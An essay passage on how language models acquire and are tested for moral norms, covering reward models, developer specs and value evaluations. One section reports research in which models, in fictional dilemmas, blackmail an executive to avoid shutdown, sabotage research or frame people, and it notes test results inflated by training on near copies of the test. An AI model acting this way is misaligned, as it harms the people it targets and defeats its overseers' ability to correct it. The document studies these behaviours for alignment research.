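Systems that learn from examples avoid part of this objection because nobody has to write the rules for them. McDowell himself says that pupils learn from a few cases, with some discussion of why each response was right, and then go on to new ones. He thinks it would be just as remarkable if they had guessed a universal formula from so little instruction. A visitor who learns Raz's standard for Byzantine churches by looking at good ones may know more than they can put into words.

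Early research found signs of such learning in language models. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) describes a "moral direction" that Schramowski and colleagues found in the way models such as GPT-3 represent phrases. This direction corresponded well to people's ratings of what is socially acceptable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Delphi, a system trained on human moral judgements, coped better with small changes of context than earlier models had. These results show that a machine can pick up moral distinctions without a written code, but not that it judges correctly, since people's ratings may be wrong.

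McDowell's argument applies to formulas that people could state and apply mechanically. A trained network may follow a pattern that nobody can state, so the argument is not a good reason to think that machines can't represent moral norms. But it does raise a doubt about how a network will treat new cases. McDowell uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who follows the instruction "add 2" correctly up to 1,000 and then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. The man's earlier correct answers didn't rule this out.

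We don't expect other people to make this kind of mistake. McDowell thinks this confidence depends on a common human nature and a shared way of life, which lead us to see the same things as similar. A network trained on human judgements may learn many of these similarities, but it has not had a human upbringing. If it agrees with experienced carers about a thousand old people living at home, that is some evidence of how it will judge the next one, but much weaker evidence of how it will judge patients on a hospital ward.

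## Teaching norms to a machine and checking them in new contexts

A network that learns from experienced carers learns those carers' norms, so someone has to decide which carers it learns from. The old woman, her children and the nurses on a hospital ward might each choose different carers. Companies that build general-purpose language models decide whose norms a model learns for everyone who uses it.

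One common approach is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers from a language model and choose the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

### Preferences or the norms of a role

Reward models usually assume that people choose by a single score *U*, with some random error:

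*probability of choosing x over y = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(x) − U(y))))*,

where *β* measures how reliably people choose the option with the higher score. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that a single score cannot represent incomplete preferences.

Suppose people comparing the care service's options choose motion sensors (A) over cameras (B) half the time, and choose sensors with faster deletion of the data (A+) over the original sensors 90 per cent of the time. The formula then gives A and B equal scores, so it predicts that people will also choose A+ over B 90 per cent of the time. But if A and B have no ranking, people may still split evenly between A+ and B. If the data contain equal numbers of the three comparisons, the best-fitting scores predict that people will choose A+ over B 64 per cent of the time, B over A 64 per cent, and A+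 over A 76 per cent. The reward model therefore ranks the cameras between the two versions of the sensors, although nobody expressed that ranking.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept using a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. They object to using preferences as the target for an assistant that helps someone with many parts of life over a long period. A person's preferences change, depend on other people's, and can adapt to bad conditions. For example, an old woman may stop wanting visitors because none ever come. An assistant could aim at what she would want if she were better informed, but that doesn't settle what it should do if those preferences also change.

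Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that developers misdescribe their own method. The people who compare answers usually judge which one is more helpful, harmless or truthful, or which one follows the instructions better, rather than report what they want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, which resemble the first result of Raz's two-stage process. An answer can be good as a summary without being good for the reader overall, so a reward model trained on summaries is a poor guide to other tasks.

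They conclude that developers should train each system to meet the standards of its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, which they describe as follows:

- It doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants, or that a preference from one context applies in another.
- When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best.
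- It pays attention to a person's values, which may take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values develop without manipulating them.
- It respects other people, so it may refuse to help someone harm them.

Like the expert torturer, a program that helps a fraudster choose victims could meet every standard of its role. The last point in the list rules out this program, but that point comes from a general concern for other people, not from the standards of fraud.

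### Combining many people's judgements

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people. There is a theoretical argument for doing something similar with everyone's preferences, which comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person, and the machine, has complete and consistent preferences, that they all agree about the probabilities, and that the machine prefers one prospect to another whenever everybody does. Then the machine's score must be a weighted sum of theirs:

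*U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)*.

The theorem does not apply if people's preferences are incomplete. Even if they are complete, someone has to decide how much one person's gain counts against another's loss, because the theorem alone does not supply these weights.

Pooling also causes practical problems. If most raters don't recognise anti-Semitic allusions, a model trained on their combined ratings may treat such allusions as harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a harm affects most, who often know more about it. In another of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that could write copyrighted stories. Developers might still give copyright holders a veto, because users' enjoyment of the stories doesn't determine whether the model should produce them.

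Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people a system affects to negotiate its standards, instead of having the system maximise a total. People who rank outcomes differently may still agree on a rule. If they can't agree, developers could use the norms people would accept under fair conditions. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, each group could have its own norms. Serious disagreement remains dangerous when one group's system harms another, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope people would at least agree on minimal safety standards.

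Like Harman's relativism, this proposal bases morality on agreement, but Harman's agreements can reflect unequal power, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues require fair ones. If fairness is a standard for every society, then two societies can negotiate different norms for their care software and both be right under the same principle. This is context-dependence, and it would become relativism only if each society's own code also determined what counted as fair. The standard of fairness is important because the agreement is hypothetical, and a developer who can decide what people would accept under "fair" conditions may never have to ask them.

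### Leaving hard choices to people

Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, proposes designing machines to recognise hard choices, meaning choices between options on a par, and giving people a role in making those choices. Some writers want machines to advise people but never decide for them. Chang thinks it is too late for that, since algorithms already decide who gets a mortgage and what news people see.

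Her reason is that when options are on a par, the way they compare never justifies a coin flip. She thinks a machine may flip a coin if it doesn't know which option is better, if the options are incomparable, or if a vague word leaves the matter indeterminate. A machine that detects only uncertainty would therefore treat some choices that a person ought to make as suitable for a coin flip.

The claim about uncertainty needs a qualification, because a nurse who doesn't know which of two drugs is safer should look it up before flipping a coin, if there is time. The claim about parity is also open to dispute, since a coin may be good enough when every option is acceptable, as Laitinen and Sahlgren suggested. But people can accept Chang's proposal without her account of parity. The old woman has good reason to want a say in how others watch over her, even if neither arrangement is better and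 a coin would be harmless.

People are too slow to make some decisions, such as those of a self-driving car. Chang's distinction between reasons based on how the options compare and outside reasons, such as saving time, offers a partial answer to this problem. In an emergency, there may be an outside reason for the car to choose arbitrarily, even if there would be none with an hour to spare.

Human review is harder to provide when decisions are frequent. Suppose a care service covers 2,000 homes, with three hard choices a day in each. At five minutes per choice, reviewing them would take 500 hours of staff time a day, or more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts. Staff under that pressure would probably start approving whatever appeared first on the screen, so their involvement would delay decisions and do little to improve them.

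The service could instead ask the old woman for general decisions. She might decide once that she wants no cameras at night, and the program could apply this until she changed her mind, referring to her only the cases her decision didn't cover. The service would also need to keep the range of acceptable weights reasonably narrow. If it accepted every weight on privacy from 0 to 1, the program would refer almost every conflict between privacy and safety to her, including many she would find easy.

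### How developers write norms down

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their language models should behave, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue, while the Model Spec consists mainly of principles and rules of action. Anthropic's approach is closer to McDowell's view that good judgement does not reduce to rules, though both companies have to train a model on what they have written.

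On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that faithfulness is the foundation but doesn't mean literal obedience. For example, a model helping someone compare job offers may consider that the person once asked for predictable hours, as long as it states this assumption and lets the person correct it.

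The norms differ in who can change them. OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025) distinguished fixed "root-level" rules from defaults that users and developers can override, because no default suits everybody. Mowshowitz reports that the new version keeps this structure and the same absolute prohibitions. Only OpenAI can issue root-level instructions. Companies that build products on the model can direct it within OpenAI's limits, and users can direct it within the limits set by OpenAI and those companies. Overriding some principles takes an explicit instruction from the user, but context alone can override the weaker guidelines.

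Under the new version, the model should also follow relevant social norms. OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style, on the grounds that good style depends on the user's language, culture and personal preferences. As in Boghossian's example of slurping noodles, one general principle, here adapting to the audience, leads to different behavior in different contexts. The principle does not extend to everything the audience might like to hear. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has said they are a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the model should still report what both supporters and critics think of it. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer such a request from their politics.

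When instructions conflict, the one from the higher level of authority prevails. If both come from the same level, the later one replaces the earlier. Mowshowitz describes a user who tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. The model should check first, but it should order the cake if the user explicitly cancels the earlier instruction. Mowshowitz would prefer to let people bind themselves more firmly.

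These rules rank sources of instructions, not values. Suppose the old woman asks a model to help her switch off the sensor that detects falls. Respect for human agency is a reason to help her, and minimising harm is a reason to leave the sensor on. If no higher-ranking instruction applies, the decision is hers, but that doesn't settle whether switching it off is a good idea. OpenAI wants the model to point out consequences she may have overlooked without replacing her judgement with its own. The model should not treat a prediction of what she would decide on reflection as her actual decision. This is close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect of a good assistant.

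OpenAI has invited the public to comment on the values in its model guidelines and how it balances them. That gives people less power than negotiation would, because the company still writes the text and sets the limits. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully behave as the new guidelines describe, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. *SpecEval* (2025) had earlier reported significant gaps between what developers promise in such documents and how their models behave. A published norm is therefore good evidence of what a developer intends, but only weak evidence of what a model will do.

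### Testing the values that models express

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a single, internally consistent utility function could describe each language model's stated preferences, based on its choices across many scenarios. They found that more capable models had more coherent preferences. They take this as evidence that models form value systems of their own, and warn that adjusting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to control it.

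A more coherent model doesn't necessarily have better values, since a thoroughly selfish person can also be consistent. Coherence may even be a fault if some options are incommensurable, because a model whose choices all fit one utility function treats those options as ranked or equally good when they are neither. A test that requires a choice every time can't show whether a model does this, for the same reason as in the experiment on soldiers' and civilians' lives.

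Research on culture gives a less orderly picture. Researchers often give a language model questions from a social survey and compare its answers with those of people in different countries. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind this method:

- **Stability.** The answers reflect something about the model and not just the way researchers designed the test.
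- **Extrapolability.** A model that matches a culture on a few issues will also match it on others.
- **Steerability.** Researchers can reliably get a model to represent a particular culture by asking it to.

They concluded from the results that these evaluations have significant limitations, and that researchers should check how robust an evaluation is before relying on it. Each assumption matters for the care service. Without stability, changing a form's layout could change a recommendation. Without extrapolability, a model that matched Indian opinion on marriage might not match it on the care of parents. Without steerability, telling the model that a family is Indian might not make it represent Indian views any better.

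*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' answers for various countries with measurements of those countries' values on six dimensions. The models gave similar answers for all the countries, near the middle of almost every dimension, and these differed markedly from the measured values. Using a language associated with the country usually helped.

Clustering of this kind can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. If three countries score 20, 50 and 80 for the importance of family duty, and a model answers 50 for each, it is right about the second country only because that country is average. The researchers therefore developed a measure that accounts for how far a model's answers are from both the measured values and the global average.

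These findings don't contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues. A model can make consistent choices between outcomes and still be bad at describing what people in a particular country value. The studies also date from early 2025, and if coherence increases with capability, newer models may be more stable. Even a perfect match with a country's survey results would have limited significance, because the surveys may lack measurement invariance and because they show what people there value on average, which may differ from what one old woman wants and from what is good for her.

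### Whether trained norms carry over

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether a model trained to behave well in one kind of situation also behaves well in others. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by doing something plainly wrong. In one, the model learns from a company's email that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it could use this to blackmail him. In others, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

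The researchers first trained the model Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI system had behaved well. This reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then produced examples in which the AI was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation as well as avoid the wrong action. They also tried a quite different set of examples, in which a person faced a dilemma and the AI only gave advice.

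| Training examples | Approximate amount of text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misconduct in the test |
|---|---|---|
| **None of these** | – | 22% |
| **Similar dilemmas, good behaviour** | 30 million | 15% |
| **Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning** | 30 million | 3% |
| **The same, with more examples** | 85 million | 1% |
| **Advice to people facing dilemmas** | 3 million | 1% |

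Training on the advice worked as well as about 28 times as much training on near copies of the test. It also carried over better to other situations, and the model trained this way had the best overall score for avoiding misconduct in a separate, broader assessment. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never used blackmail but misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those dilemmas.

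The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered a lot. To produce the advice, the researchers had a model write an answer and then rewrite it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. When they left out the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent instead of 1 per cent. This fits McDowell's account of how pupils learn, but it doesn't prove that the model grasped the reasons, because rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways.

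Training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave admirably also helped, though few of these resembled the test. With a large collection of both, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In a related experiment, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through a further round of reinforcement learning. But the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", which suggests they had learned to describe the character more fully than they had adopted it.

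The instructions that produced the best ethical reasoning told the model to work within society's established rules, argue openly against any it found unjust, and leave the final decision to people. The model can then follow a rule and still call it unjust, much as Valentini thinks people can owe respect to norms they reject. A relativist who thinks the local code settles what is right would have no reason to tell the model to argue against it. Following local rules while objecting to them is sensible for dress codes and office procedures, but it would be a poor policy in a society that approved of *tsujigiri*, unless the model were exempt from any rule that required it to help with serious harm.

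The study is good evidence that some norms can carry over to situations unlike those in training. It is less informative about the comparisons philosophers find hard, because almost everyone agrees that the model should not blackmail Kyle. A model could learn to avoid blackmail everywhere and still apply the wrong balance of privacy and safety on a hospital ward. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments mainly used small and medium-sized models, and that their tests can't rule out misconduct in untested situations.

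### A checking procedure

To find out which norm a model applies, a tester can ask it about one case and then change the case in four ways. Suppose the case is the old woman who lives alone, and the question is whether sensors or cameras would take better care of her overall. The tester should let the model answer that one is better, that they are equally good, or that neither is better and they are not equally good. Since a model may answer differently each time, the tester should ask about every version many times. The tester should also write down in advance which facts ought to matter, because it is easy to invent a reason for any result afterwards.

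| Change | Example | If the answer changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Irrelevant wording** | List the cameras first | The answer depends partly on the wording | It may reflect a stable norm |
| **A relevant circumstance** | She has fallen twice this month | The model may be responding to context | The model may be ignoring an important fact, or the fact may not be enough to change the ranking |
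| **A small improvement** | The company deletes sensor data sooner | The original options may have been equally good or nearly so | The model may be treating them as unranked, or failing to register the improvement |
| **The culture described** | She lives in a different country | The model may be assuming different facts or applying a different standard | It may be applying one standard, or knowing too little about the country |

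The test that changes the wording comes first because the other results are hard to interpret without it. If a model prefers the sensors 85 per cent of the time when they are listed first and 35 per cent when they are listed second, a later change of 20 points might have nothing to do with values. Other seemingly irrelevant details can also have large effects. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in a fictional dilemma when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

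When a relevant circumstance changes, the direction in which the model's judgement shifts matters as much as whether it shifts. Two recent falls should make the model favour cameras more, and a son who wants to use them to control his mother should make it favour them less. A model that favours cameras more in both cases may simply be responding to any sign of trouble.

The small improvement is useful only if the model rates it as an improvement, so the tester should first have it compare the two versions of the sensors. If the model rated the original sensors and the cameras equally good, it should now rank the improved sensors above the cameras, and its answers are inconsistent if it still rates the two equally good. If its answer both before and after the improvement is that neither option is better and that they are not equally good, its answers fit incommensurability. A second improvement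 would help show whether the model is just failing to detect small differences.

A change of culture is the hardest to interpret, because naming a country also suggests facts about it. A model may recommend cameras less often in one country because it assumes that relatives there visit every day. To check this, the tester can specify the visits, the neighbours' attitudes and the woman's own wishes, and change only the country. If the difference disappears, the model was probably filling in missing circumstances, and the tester should ask whether its assumptions were accurate or just stereotypes. If the difference remains, the model may be applying a separate standard to each society, as a relativist would, or bias may be overriding the stated facts.

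Another useful test is to change the culture of the person asking while keeping the woman in the same society. A model that gives a Greek user and an Indian user opposite verdicts about her is either behaving like an appraiser relativist or telling each user what it predicts they will like. A tester can also describe a society that approves of something cruel, such as locking old people in their rooms for convenience. Local approval may change what the neighbours will say, but it doesn't make the confinement less cruel.

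A model could pass all these checks and still apply the wrong norm. Suppose its answers never take into account the time that daughters spend on unpaid nursing. They could still stay the same when the options are reordered, respond sensibly to falls and visits, and be the same for every country. If the people who rated the model's training examples also took the daughters' work for granted, comparing its answers with theirs won't reveal the mistake. The tester would need an argument that the daughters' time counts, and could then add that time to the list of facts that ought to change the answer.

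Checks can also become less reliable if developers train a model on them. Training on near copies of a test made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look safer on that test than it was in other situations, and the same could happen with questions about sensors and cameras. Testers should therefore keep some cases out of the training data, including a few that are very different from those in it, such as a dispute over who inherits a farm.
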